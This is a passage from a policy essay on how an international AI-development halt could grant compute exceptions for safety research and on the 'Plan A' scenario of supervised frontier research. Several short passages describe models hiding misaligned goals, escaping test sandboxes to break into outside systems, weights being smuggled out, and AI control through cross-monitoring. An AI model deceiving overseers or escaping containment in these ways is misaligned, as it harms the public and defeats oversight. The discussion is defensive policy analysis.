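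Scholefield and colleagues ask for less certainty. They mention the American nuclear regulator's goal that a reactor should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage each year, and suggest that AI developers might likewise have to show that risks stay below a set level. These risks are hard to measure. The British institute has said that present tests cannot certify a system as safe, and small changes in the wording of a test can change a model's score considerably. A developer could also pass the tests without doing safety research. A company with a new commercial model could qualify as easily as a university team, perhaps more easily, since it could afford better audits.

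The institutes would also have to trust one another. Some tests require secret access to a model, which a state might grant only to its own institute, so the others would have to accept that institute's results. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

A few of the proposals they review would give the exception to an institution. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would let only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory train models above 10^23 FLOP, and would bar everyone, including the laboratory, from exceeding 2.5 x 10^25. The laboratory would also study alignment. Giving one laboratory the exception would settle who supplies the chips, and officials would not have to judge outside applicants, but researchers outside the laboratory would have to persuade it to run their experiments. Scholefield and colleagues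 reject any special exemption for an international research institute, so such a laboratory would face the same tests as a company.

Under the MIRI draft, PauseAI's plan and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, approval of a run depends on whether it is safe. None of them requires the applicant to show that the research needs the run. An international body that wanted to keep exceptions rare would have to add that requirement.

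### Whether one government should be able to refuse

The veto in the MIRI draft would let either the United States or China block research that every independent expert considered necessary. Neither would have to give a reason, and either could block a rival's experiment for a purpose unrelated to safety, such as winning a trade concession.

The drafters' main reason for the veto is that no agreement can work without both countries. These countries lead AI development, and neither is likely to accept rules that the other can change against its will. The Council also has only two members, so the only alternative to requiring both to agree is letting one decide alone.

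The earlier text avoided this with a Council of fifteen members, five permanent and ten elected. If all fifteen voted, ten could approve an exception over the objections of both the United States and China. That protects research from a single hostile government, but it would make the agreement harder for either country to sign. A state outvoted on a run it considered dangerous could leave only after twelve months' notice, and would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

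The later draft is in some ways more favourable to applicants. The earlier draft required a safety team to win a two-thirds vote for each exception. Now the technical body can grant an exception itself, and the exception stands unless a Council member objects. Scher and colleagues argue that this lets specialists decide quickly, and that a small Council can respond faster than a large one. This advantage would shrink if the Council grew, since every new member would get a veto. Adding Britain, France and Russia would bring the number of governments with a veto to five.

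Scher and colleagues also want the agreement to withstand short-term pressure to relax it, so changes need consensus. They warn that developers could accidentally and irreversibly cross a dangerous threshold. A team wrongly refused can apply again, so erring towards refusal makes sense if the halt lasts for decades. But Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement might fail. If it collapsed after a few years, the research blocked by a veto might have been the last chance to make the next models safer.

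The draft gives both governments some reason to allow useful experiments. The technical body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China, including reports on declared training runs, so neither could easily keep a safety discovery to itself. But each country would also learn anything from the experiment that might help it build stronger AI, and a government that thought its rival would benefit more could still refuse to allow it.

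States could narrow the veto without abolishing it. The Council might agree in advance on a class of low-risk runs, such as repeating an old model's training with some of the data removed, and give up its right to veto individual projects within that class. The draft lets the Council delegate powers to the technical body, but each member keeps its veto over how the body uses them, so giving up that veto would require an amendment.

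## How a request for research compute could be handled

In an online discussion of the MIRI draft, one commenter guessed how research exceptions would work. A team of safety researchers at DARPA, the American military's research agency, would tell the international body that it could not continue without a large amount of compute. The body would ask a panel of independent researchers to check. If they confirmed that only more compute would help this team, the body would commission a data centre for the work. The commenter expected governments and armed forces to keep studying AI safety throughout a halt, and to get larger resources by petitioning the body.

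No published draft specifies such a procedure. Negotiators could borrow from the IAEA's 1956 statute, which sets out how countries may request nuclear material and equipment, and from proposals for international AI laboratories and expert panels. They would have to invent the remaining steps.

An imaginary request shows what each step might involve. Suppose a university team in Brazil has removed everything about biological weapons from a large body of training data. With ordinary approval, it has trained models of up to 10^24 FLOP on the remaining data, and they can provide almost no useful information about such weapons. But the larger models score slightly higher than the smaller ones on tests of this knowledge. The team suspects that a big enough model would infer the missing information from ordinary biology, and wants to test this by training one with 5 x 10^25 FLOP. That is 50 times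 the MIRI draft's training limit, and about a nineteenth of the estimated training compute for GPT-6 Astra.

### The application

Only member states can ask the IAEA for help with a project, and they must explain its purpose and extent. If the same rule applied to AI research, the international body could hold a government responsible when a team broke its promises. But a government could decline to forward requests from researchers it disliked, or whose findings might embarrass a national company. It would be fairer to let teams apply directly, and to ask their governments only to admit inspectors and enforce the conditions.

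The body could base its paperwork on the rules that Scher and colleagues wrote for runs below the training limit. Under those rules, the technical body's staff examine the training data under supervision, with a log of who has seen what and safeguards against copying. They may refuse the run if they don't get enough access. An application for an exception should also contain the results of smaller experiments, the alternatives the team has rejected, and a plan for the finished model.

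The Brazilian team asks for 10,000 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, about 10^15 useful operations a second for each chip, the arithmetic is:

10,000 x 10^15 = 10^19 FLOP per second

5 x 10^25 / 10^19 = 5 x 10^6 seconds ≈ 58 days

The run would take about 13.9 million chip-hours, which would cost about $42 million at an illustrative $3 per chip-hour. Scaling up the 2025 figure of around $1 million for 10^24 FLOP gives a similar estimate of $50 million. Rental prices vary with the supplier and contract length, and a halt would change them a great deal.

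The team could overlook two requirements. The MIRI draft counts selecting training data as a training method, so the team's filter must be on the list of approved techniques. The filter would already have been approved for the earlier runs, but the team would need new approval if it changed the filter for the larger run. The team would also have to describe any post-training it planned, such as training the model to answer test questions properly. A cluster of this size would exceed the separate post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in less than three hours.

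Applicants will be tempted to ask for more compute than their planned runs require, sometimes with good reason, because large training runs crash and engineers have to repeat parts of them. The body could approve a reserve for these repeats and let the inspectors release it only after they have seen a failure themselves.

### Whether the research needs the run

Before the IAEA's board approves a project, Article XI of the Agency's statute requires it to consider whether the project is useful and feasible, whether the applicant has adequate plans, money and staff, and whether the safety standards are good enough. The board must also consider the fair distribution of the Agency's resources and the special needs of poorer regions. The Agency can send its own staff or experts from any member state to examine a project on site, if the applicant agrees to them.

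An international AI body could adopt most of this list unchanged, except the rule that the board should consider whether the applicant is unable to get the materials and equipment for itself. During a halt, nobody could lawfully get the compute for a run above the training limit, so every applicant would pass this test. The panel would instead have to judge whether the team could find its answer without the run, which is harder.

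The statute is also a better guide to writing such a procedure than to how well one works, because most countries obtained their reactors and fuel directly from supplier states rather than through the Agency.

Public supercomputing programmes have more practice with research requests. EuroHPC, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers, and the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource both ask applicants to justify the computer time they want and have experts assess the proposals. The experts can tell when a team has asked for ten times too much. But they are allocating time on machines that somebody will use anyway, so they mostly compare one proposal with another. A panel on exceptions should be willing to refuse every request it receives in a year and leave the chips switched off.

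Nobody can prove that only more compute would help. The panel can only rule out the alternatives that somebody has thought of. For the Brazilian team there are at least three:

- It could study an existing large model. But companies trained those models on data that included the dangerous material, and deleting knowledge from a finished model is a different experiment from never supplying it.
- A company might have trained a large model on filtered data before the halt and kept its records. The international body could ask.
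- The team could train more models below the limit and extrapolate. This is cheap and legal, but the team's whole worry is that the trend may change at larger sizes.

The panel could also publish a summary of the question and give other researchers 30 days to suggest an experiment that would answer it using less compute. Rival teams have good reason to find one, since they want the same chips.

In this case somebody suggests an intermediate run of 7 x 10^24 FLOP. It would still need an exception, because it is seven times the limit, but it would take only eight days and cost about $6 million. If the model scored high on tests of biological weapons knowledge, the filter would have failed and the larger run would be unnecessary. The panel recommends permitting the intermediate run, and permitting the full one only if the result leaves the question open. It also asks the team to write down beforehand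 which scores would count as failure, because a team that wanted the larger model could otherwise call almost any result unclear.

### Choosing the reviewers

Independent reviewers would be hard to find. Most of the people best able to judge a run of 5 x 10^25 FLOP have carried one out at a company that may want its own exception or may not want a competitor to get one. Many people in the field also know each other. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the kind of research their agreement restricts.

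The United Nations faced a version of this problem when its members agreed in 2024 to create an independent scientific panel on AI. While they were negotiating its rules, *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) recommended a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government. The UN Secretary-General would draw up a list of experts from open nominations, and a council of 40 member states would approve it. Working groups of similar size could each include up to three specialists with industry ties.

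Governments had more control over the advisers to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. Thirty countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) each nominated a representative. Canada's was its chief science adviser. Governments are more likely to listen to advisers they nominated, but an adviser may find it awkward to disagree with the government that nominated them.

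Open nomination suits exceptions better. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China can already veto any exception, so they don't need seats on the panel to protect their interests. If the panel had no government nominees, everyone could also see more clearly when a government had vetoed something the scientists recommended.

Both of these groups were meant to inform governments in general. A panel on exceptions would need stricter rules about conflicts of interest, because its members could be deciding whether a colleague got $42 million of compute. The body could require reviewers to declare their shares, grants, employers and recent co-authors, and to stand aside if they had a request of their own pending. Reviewers could also promise not to join the applicant's team for two years. The body could draw the reviewers for each case by lot from a standing pool, so that applicants would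 not know whom to lobby.

For the Brazilian request, the body draws two people who have trained large models, two specialists in biological weapons and a statistician. One of the five has ties to an AI company, which is about the share Morse and colleagues would allow in a working group. If the body excluded that person too, the panel might have nobody who knew how such training runs go wrong.

### Whether the run is safe enough to attempt

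Reviewers who have just concluded that an experiment is important may start to look for reasons to think it safe, so different people should judge the danger. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a similar separation inside a single national or international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as able as people across most kinds of mental work. One team would manage the risks, and another would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each checkpoint in development. An international body could ask for the first estimate before training began.

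Reviewing need and danger separately matters most when a greater need for compute comes with greater danger. The commenter who suggested the petition thought that the experiments requiring so much compute might be attempts to build AI systems that do safety research themselves. A panel might well agree that these experiments need that much compute. But Scher and colleagues doubt that the first systems able to do such research would be trustworthy or controllable. They expect that more capable systems would have a better chance of solving the problem but would be more dangerous to create. A danger review could therefore refuse a request that had easily passed the test of need.

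The Brazilian run is a much easier case. Its reviewers can compare it with models that were trained with more compute before the halt and have been in use for years. The comparison holds only if the team uses old methods. If training methods kept getting three times more efficient each year, after two years 5 x 10^25 FLOP would achieve what once took 4.5 x 10^26, almost half the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. So the reviewers require a training method from before the halt, with nothing new except the filter.

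They also notice that the filter removes only one kind of dangerous knowledge. A model that knew nothing about viruses could still be good at breaking into computers. The team therefore has to test for other dangerous abilities during training, and to stop if the model does better on those tests than the strongest model already in public use. Testers can still miss an ability that appears only when somebody asks for it in the right way. That would be a serious objection to a run of record size, but it is less worrying here because several companies have already done larger runs.

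### The decision and the permit

The two reports go to the Director-General, who decides. A workable procedure would give the United States and China a deadline, say 30 days, to veto the project. After that, they could stop it only if new evidence of danger appeared. With another 30 days for suggestions of cheaper experiments and 60 for the two reviews, the team would have its answer in four months, about twice as long as the run would take. A slower timetable might do more harm than the delay suggests. The IAEA's board approves its programme of technical assistance once a year, and if compute requests were handled the same way, a team that missed the date would have to keep its engineers waiting or lose them.

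An approval should take the form of a contract. When the IAEA approves a project, it signs an agreement with the member state that covers materials, charges, safety conditions, rights to any inventions and how to settle disputes. The state must also accept inspection and promise that the help will not further any military purpose. A similar promise for AI exceptions would exclude some of the most likely applicants, including the DARPA team in the original suggestion. States could instead require military teams to work under the same inspectors as everyone else and give their results to the international body. China would still have some reason to object, because an American military team would learn how to run a large training project.

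An AI agreement should also copy the IAEA statute's rule that a country leaving the agency is still bound by the project agreements it has signed. Without such a rule, a government could get permission for a large training run, wait until the model was finished, then leave the halt and keep the model.

The Brazilian permit specifies the site, the code and the data, and allows 5.7 x 10^25 FLOP for the two runs together. It expires after 120 days. Anything else, including further training of the finished model, requires a new application.

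Governments could still trade approvals. If the United States wanted an exception for one of its own laboratories, it might approve a Chinese project in return, whatever the reviewers had recommended. The body could make such trades more embarrassing by publishing the reviewers' recommendation and requiring a government to give written reasons whenever it used its veto, but publication would not stop a bad project that both governments wanted.

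### Supplying the chips

A permit for research that needs 10,000 H100s is of little use to a university that does not own them. The international body could provide the compute by running its own laboratory, commissioning a facility for one project, or licensing an existing data centre in a member state.

| | Laboratory run by the body | Facility commissioned for one project | Licensed national facility |
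|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the chips | The international body | The body or its contractor, until the project ends | The existing owner, under national law |
| How soon work could start | Quickly, once the laboratory exists | Slowly if someone has to build it, quickly if the body rents chips | Quickly |
| Access for outside teams | Depends on the laboratory's managers | Reserved for the approved team | Depends on the owner and the host government |
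| Main danger | Managers favour their own projects and seek larger ones | The chips remain after the project ends | The host government seizes the chips or the model |

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) give the most detailed plan for a laboratory of this kind in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to train models above a compute threshold, for which they suggest 10^24 FLOP. Its researchers would begin with models about as capable as the largest of the time, such as GPT-4, and try to build equally capable ones that they could prove safe. They would slowly move on to more capable models if they succeeded, and stop and wait for new evidence if they failed.

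MAGIC would have its own research programme, so the Brazilian team would have to persuade MAGIC's managers to take an interest in filtered data. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that this centralisation could slow safety research, since a variety of groups would probably make faster progress. As an alternative, they mention a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. In a footnote they also suggest a "compute bank", a central stock of computing power that outside researchers could use remotely while its operators monitored their work.

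The compute bank is close to what the commenter had in mind, but its users would connect remotely, and Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC's own machines cut off from the internet. A closely monitored connection might be good enough for an ordinary experiment on an existing model, but for a training run 50 times above the limit, it would be safer to make the team travel to the machines.

Building a new data centre for one project would be wasteful. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the Brazilian team's 10,000 would cost more than $300 million, excluding the building and its power supply. That is about seven times the rent for the full run. The chips would also remain connected and ready to use on day 59, and could complete a run at the MIRI draft's training limit of 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours. The IAEA's statute addresses a similar problem by letting the Agency require countries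 to deposit surplus nuclear material with it, to prevent stockpiling. A country can ask for the material back when it has an approved use for it. An AI body could likewise collect the chips, or at least remove the fast connections between them.

So "commissioning" would usually mean renting. Unless states had destroyed them, there should be plenty of chips to rent during a halt, because companies would have lost their main reason for keeping such large connected clusters. But wherever a data centre is located, the host country's police and soldiers can enter it. The IAEA's statute requires the Agency to spread the nuclear material it stores so that no one country or region holds a large share. Spreading research compute across several medium-sized sites would give the same protection, though each site would need its own guards and inspectors.

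Two other rules in the IAEA's statute would be useful to a body that supplied compute. A country that gives the Agency material cannot choose which project receives it, so a donor cannot use its contribution to get its own scientists' projects approved. The Agency's inspectors must also examine its own operations, as well as those of member states. An international laboratory would especially need this second rule, because its managers would otherwise supervise themselves.

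For the Brazilian project, the body rents 10,000 H100s in a monitored data centre in Canada, whose government neither sponsors the team nor has a veto. The two runs cost about $48 million in total at the illustrative price. If teams had to pay this themselves, only companies and rich governments would apply. If the body pays, the money comes from the United States and China, which fund it. They could discourage research they disliked by underfunding the body, without using a veto.

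### Supervising the run

A hidden run of 10^24 FLOP would use only 2 per cent of the compute that the Brazilian team needs for its main run. Engineers could explain away a loss of that size as crashes and slow connections, so comparing the electricity bill with the planned FLOP would not be enough. Inspectors would also need to record what each group of chips was doing and repeat small samples of the calculation to check that the results matched.

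The MIRI draft lets the technical body approve a set of small changes in advance, so that engineers can deal with routine problems without stopping. The engineers must report each change when they make it. The technical body can also ask for checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and can order a pause if it sees worrying abilities. In the Brazilian case, the team saves a checkpoint after every 10^25 FLOP, or about every 12 days. A separate group of testers examines each checkpoint, following the division of labour in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*.

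A pause that left 10,000 chips idle, at $3 per chip per hour, would cost $720,000 a day. If the team had to pay for this, its members would be inclined to dispute worrying test results, and the inspectors would know how much their caution was costing. The body should pay for pauses, and the permit should list the results that trigger one automatically, so that no individual has to defend the decision as the cost rises.

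The team also has to contain the model. Suppose testers tell a model that everything around it is simulated, but mistakenly leave it connected to the internet. The model could then break into outsiders' real computer systems while working on its task.

A model that is only being trained on text has few opportunities to act on anything outside the building. The risk rises at checkpoints, when testers give it tools and tasks. Someone other than the testers should confirm that the machines are disconnected, and check again before every test. A written assurance from the team would be weak evidence, because testers who had left a machine connected by mistake would not know it.

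People can also carry a model out of the building. A model with 600 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 1.2 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The MIRI draft forbids inspectors from removing storage devices or data from a training site, which protects the developer from spies among the inspectors. The same rule should apply to the team.

Hausenloy and colleagues would go much further. MAGIC's scientists would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks and have their private lives monitored. They could go to prison for revealing secrets, and would promise not to do similar work after leaving. *Taking control* (2023), which repeats the proposal for MAGIC, adds regular tests of the laboratory's defences. As evidence that such secrecy can work, Hausenloy and colleagues point out that the United States hid the nature of the Manhattan Project, its wartime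 programme to build the atomic bomb, while 130,000 people worked on it. The United States did hide the project from the public, but Soviet spies inside it were sending designs to Moscow.

Few academics would accept conditions like these for one experiment. The conditions would also be excessive for the Brazilian model, since companies have already released models of comparable ability. Searches at the door, two-person access to the machines and a log of every copy would be more proportionate. The body could reserve MAGIC's rules for projects whose theft would give someone an ability that nobody else had.

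### Disposing of the model

The project ends with a new model that nobody else could lawfully have trained. The IAEA's arrangements are least helpful at this point. Inspectors can weigh the nuclear material that a country returns and compare it with what the country received, but when a team hands over a model, they can't tell from the handover whether it has kept another copy. They can only rely on the controls that were in place while the model existed, so its disposal has to be settled in the permit before training starts.

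Deleting the model immediately would be simplest, but it would also destroy evidence that other scientists would need if they doubted the result or thought of a test the team had not tried. Article IV of the MIRI draft entitles the technical body to a copy of the final model on request but contains no rule about what the developer must do with its own copy.

The permit for the Brazilian model requires the team to delete everything except one copy, which stays at the Canadian site for two years. Outside researchers can submit questions for the model, and staff check the answers before releasing them. After two years, the technical body deletes the copy unless a new panel finds a reason to keep it longer.

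The permit also forbids the team to sell the model or offer it as a service. If the filter worked, the result would be a capable general-purpose model with an unusually good safety record, and hospitals and companies would want to use it. If a firm could keep such a model, it would have a strong motive to describe a commercial project as safety research. Requiring the firm to give up the model after the experiment would remove much of that motive. People will complain about the waste, particularly if the model could help with medicine, and governments may find the complaints hard to resist. The best answer would be to treat wider use as a separate request, with a new review of the danger and a different owner.

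### Publishing the results

Safety research helps other people only if it is shared, but some findings would also help them build stronger or more dangerous systems. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want MAGIC to examine all its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states. In their example, scientists at MAGIC might look for ways to get the same ability from smaller models, because smaller models are easier to control. Anyone who learned the method could instead apply it to the largest models and make them much more capable.

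The Brazilian team's main finding, whether filtering still works at 5 x 10^25 FLOP, is harmless and would be useful to future developers. The team can report it in a paragraph. It should not publish the list of documents it removed or the correct answers to the test questions, because both would help anyone who wanted to make a biological weapon. Reviewers would have to decide whether to allow publication of details such as how the filter recognises a dangerous document, which would help developers copy the filter but might also help someone get around it.

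Under the MIRI draft, the technical body's Research Controls division would probably make these decisions. Its officials would find it safer to suppress a paper than to release one, because they could be blamed if a released paper caused harm. A 60-day deadline would help, with the team free to publish if the division had not objected to a specific passage by then.

Suppression could also hide failures. If the filter stopped working at this size, a government that had already told its citizens that filtered models were safe might prefer to keep the result secret. The body could prevent this by publishing a short notice when it grants each permit, with the project's question and the scores that would count as success or failure, and by announcing the outcome whatever it was. The full paper could be published later or not at all.

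### Appeals

An appeal should concern faults in the procedure: a reviewer with an undeclared interest, a missed deadline, or evidence that the panel ignored. It should not reopen the scientific question, because refusals usually result from scientific disagreement and a second group of scientists is not obviously more likely to be right than the first. Three people from the standing pool who had no part in the case could hear the appeal within 30 days. If they found a fault, they would send the request to new reviewers, not grant the exception themselves.

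Under the IAEA's statute, disputes about its meaning go to the International Court of Justice unless the parties agree on another method. The Court hears cases between states, so the Brazilian scientists would depend on their government to bring one, and cases often take years. The Court would be better suited to disputes about who owns a discovery, or whether a host country has broken its promise to admit inspectors.

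Opponents of a project should be able to appeal too. Most research funders let only rejected applicants appeal, because funding a mediocre project does little harm to anyone else, but a dangerous training run could harm everyone. If a biologist in Kenya saw the notice of the Brazilian project and knew why the filter would fail badly, the body should hear that objection before the chips were switched on. To limit delays, it could accept objections for 30 days and dismiss those that only repeated what the reviewers had already considered.

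An order to stop, by contrast, would stay in force during an appeal. If inspectors halted the run on day 40, the machines would stay off until somebody had decided the team's appeal. A wrongly halted project would lose some rent and a few weeks, but it could continue from its last checkpoint. No appeal could overturn a veto by the United States or China, unless the two governments agreed to this when they signed.

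## The case for continuing frontier research under joint supervision

The Brazilian team would wait four months for permission to do two months of training. Under Plan A, it could begin once it had raised the money. The plan would let anyone buy compute in the data centres where companies develop frontier models, with the same access to those models as the companies' own researchers have. Buyers would need no exception, because frontier research would be legal, apart from the kinds governments had agreed to ban.

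Plan A is the main story in *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it, according to *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. They subtitled their announcement of the scenario "The least bad plan we currently know of".

In the scenario, AI companies would build superintelligence in 2030 if nobody intervened. The United States and China stop large-scale AI development for about six months in 2029, then let it resume under a ceiling on how capable models may be. Both countries raise the ceiling together and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they hold it at the level of the best human experts and put enormous numbers of AIs at that level to work on alignment. They allow superintelligence in 2040, though the plan lets them keep waiting if nobody has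 solved alignment by then.

### The four principles

In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo summarized the plan in four principles: buying time, making research totally transparent, spreading AI widely and making progress reversible.

Gaining time means preventing an intelligence explosion, in which AIs do the research that produces better AIs, which then do that research faster. Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. He doubts a few months' delay would be enough to solve alignment, because a clever model with the wrong goals might hide them until it no longer needed to. Developers would probably also have to stop several times and restart some training runs with a different design. Plan A would therefore ban explosive progress but let AI improve every year. Most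 of the improvement would come from larger training runs, because better training methods spread too easily to secret projects.

The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, explains how total research transparency would open almost all of this work to the public. Companies would train models only in research data centres, where American and Chinese auditors would check that the companies logged everything they did. Nobody could directly view the models' parameters, but outsiders could request almost anything else, including the code and the AIs' written reasoning, or have an AI search the records and write a report. Customers would use finished models in separate data centres that could not train new ones.

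To prevent theft of the parameters, the research data centres would send out only about one megabyte of information per second. A thief using the whole connection could still send out the 1.2-terabyte model mentioned earlier in two weeks. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A's text, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that smuggling a model out over the network would take decades, but a model would have to be about 500 times as large for the transfer to take even 20 years. The plan's better protection is that everything sent out would also go into a public archive, so a thief would have to disguise the parameters as something else.

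Plan A predicts that openness would make companies less eager to compete on dangerous methods. Current models often reason in readable text, which helps people supervise them. A company might gain an advantage by letting its models reason in strings of numbers that nobody can read, and its competitors might feel forced to copy it. Under Plan A, competitors would get the method at once, so the company would gain little by developing it. A reader objected that being first would still be worth something. Dean has since accepted on a podcast that most of the slowdown in new methods would have to come from regulation.

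Openness would also help anyone cheating with a secret project. The paper very roughly estimates that about 67 per cent of progress in training methods would leak to secret projects under total transparency, against 14 per cent if researchers lived inside sealed data centres and could send nothing out. It accepts the leaks because it treats bad regulation as a greater worry than secret projects. Its main remedy is to discourage the invention of better training methods, which could also hinder safety researchers who want to try new ones.

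Spreading AI widely means letting other companies and countries catch up with the leaders, so that no company or government has the strongest AI to itself. Kokotajlo thinks this would follow naturally from slower progress and open research. It would also bring many more people into safety research. In 2026 only a small fraction of people with the right skills can study the newest models, because most work outside the leading companies.

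Progress must be reversible because the world would keep building chips during the deal. If the deal broke down, companies could start an intelligence explosion with far more compute than they had before the deal. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates how much worse this could be. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 (5^2 = 25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (5^4 = 625 times faster). Plan A would deal with this by having the new chips destroyed if the deal failed.

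### Threatening one another's chips

Each government would be able to disable or destroy the other's new chips. American companies would build data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and Chinese companies would build theirs in Canada. The chips would stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted "continue" messages from the rival government. If China caught the United States secretly training a forbidden model, it could withhold the messages or bomb the buildings, and the United States could respond in the same way. The proposal's term for this is mutually assured compute destruction. The data centres would be in third countries so that an attack would not hit either power's own territory and start a world war.

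Monitoring would be fairly cheap. About 99 per cent of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare, according to 80,000 Hours. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre.

It is less clear that a government would carry out its threat. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that fires first expects to be hit in return. In Plan A, a country punishes cheating by firing first, and Forethought points out that this fear would protect the cheat. If the United States broke the deal, China would have to choose between racing to catch up and starting an exchange that destroyed both countries' data centres.

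China would also come out of that exchange relatively weaker. In the scenario, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20 per cent. Both keep some chips in storage, safe from attack, in proportion to their shares before the deal, which were 80 per cent for the United States and 8 per cent for China. If China punished the United States, its compute would fall from more than half of the American total to a tenth.

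Destroying data centres would not be enough, because robots could soon build new chip factories. China would also have to destroy the factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Companies would lobby hard against this, and a president who had not negotiated the deal might no longer think AI dangerous enough to justify the destruction. Forethought suggests programming very reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then wreck both economies before anyone checked it.

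False alarms are a bigger problem with AI than with nuclear weapons. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that radar can show when a country has launched its missiles. The evidence that a country had begun a dangerous AI project would often be the opinion of experts, who might disagree. A government might also attack for an unrelated reason. For instance, if China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by destroying everyone's chips.

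### Deciding what research to allow

Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies, and there would be no global regulator. Each country would see what researchers in other countries were doing and object if it wanted something banned. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post by a reader of the plan on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this openness as the main way countries would decide their rules.

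Governments would have to agree on a schedule for raising the capability ceiling and on which training methods to ban. They would also have to judge which lines of research were likely to improve safety enough to justify making AI more capable. The panel in the Brazilian example faced a similar question about a single run, but under Plan A officials would have to notice a worrying project among thousands already under way.

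The *AI 2040 transparency plan* relies on outsiders to help governments notice problems. Today, officials who want advice on the newest models have to ask people at the companies they are trying to regulate, since few others have seen the evidence. If the research were public, academics and rival companies could examine it too, and a company that wanted to hide a forbidden training run in its logs could not predict what they would look for. Outside scrutiny would help less if both governments had seen the same evidence and disagreed about what it meant.

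The critic calls Plan A half a deal because it describes in detail how countries would watch and threaten each other, but has no procedure for settling a disagreement before they carry out the threats. The quarrel described earlier between the American president and Xi Jinping is an example from the scenario itself. In general, countries would ban whatever most of them considered unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout". The critic argues that agreements normally exist to narrow such bargaining, and cites the World Trade Organization, whose dispute system can reach a different result than raw power would. The critic also asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", since a government would hesitate to put its economy at a rival's mercy without knowing how they would settle disputes.

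The critic also suspects that the gap would be hard to fill. A procedure that suited the United States would tend not to suit China, and neither would want a third country to have the deciding vote.

One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and still thought it had made the best choice. The author offered to adopt a better system if somebody designed one, and argued that open research and the threat to chips would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise a response to each dispute. The critic answered that the lack of structure could prevent countries from signing at all, because the danger from AI would seem vague to a leader in Beijing or Washington compared with the definite danger of giving power over the national economy to a rival.

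The author's reply shows that Plan A might be better than no agreement, but does not explain why two suspicious governments would sign it. The MIRI draft is clearer on this point, because either government can block a run by vetoing its exception. Under Plan A, a disputed project would continue until the objecting government had applied enough pressure to stop it. Negotiators could fix part of this with an interim rule, for example by letting either government suspend a new training method for 90 days while their scientists examined it. Governments could abuse this rule to delay a rival, but it would give them time to talk before anyone threatened a data centre.

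### Why not simply wait longer?

Supporters of Plan A expect any agreement to break down eventually, and want to finish the necessary research before it does. Alexander notes that the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He concludes that countries should plan to get what they want from an AI deal within a decade or two.

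Suppose that a deal has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year. Its chance of surviving for a given time is then:

10 years: 0.95^10 ≈ 60 per cent

30 years: 0.95^30 ≈ 21 per cent

If researchers could solve alignment in ten years working with increasingly capable models, but would need 30 years without them, they would be almost three times as likely to finish in time under Plan A. Plan A's growing stock of chips might make it more fragile, but it would keep an advantage until its yearly chance of collapse reached about 14 per cent.

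Nobody knows the real figure, and it might change over time. A deal could become stronger as governments got used to it, or weaker as they forgot why they had signed. A supporter of Plan A, commenting on the MIRI draft, reported that such agreements often broke down in war games. War games can reveal weaknesses that negotiators have missed, but the players' assumptions strongly influence how often agreements fail in them.

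The comparison also treats every collapse as equally bad. By Forethought's figures, a collapse in 2040 would leave people less than a day to respond to an intelligence explosion, unless governments had actually destroyed the chips. A collapse after a long halt could be much slower, especially if countries had dismantled their chip factories. The reader who proposed dismantling them thinks such a halt might last a very long time and that the world would probably improve meanwhile. If the great powers of 2126 got on as well as France and Germany do now, the reader would feel much better about slowly restarting AI development.

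Supporters of Plan A have other reasons to move quickly. Astral Codex Ten reports the team's estimate that governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A secret project using the rest would eventually reach an intelligence explosion, though it might take more than a decade. Chips and training methods would also keep improving, until a university could train a model that once needed an enormous data centre. Alexander adds that a long delay would leave the world exposed to other dangers that advanced AI might help prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Given these dangers, he thinks a delay of decades would be justified, but not one of centuries.

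How much time Plan A would save depends on how far people could trust AIs to do the research. Kokotajlo thinks a decade would probably be too short if only humans did the work. He finds it plausible that a billion AIs, each as good as a human researcher and thinking a hundred times faster, could finish in a few years if they were honest and had the right goals.

Because the AIs might not have the right goals at first, the plan relies on what researchers call control, which means preventing an AI from doing serious harm even if it tries to. The AIs would stay in guarded data centres, monitored by AIs from other companies and countries. People would constantly test the defences, sometimes with models they had trained to misbehave. If control stopped working before AIs reached expert level, governments would have to keep the limit on AI capabilities lower, and the research would take longer.

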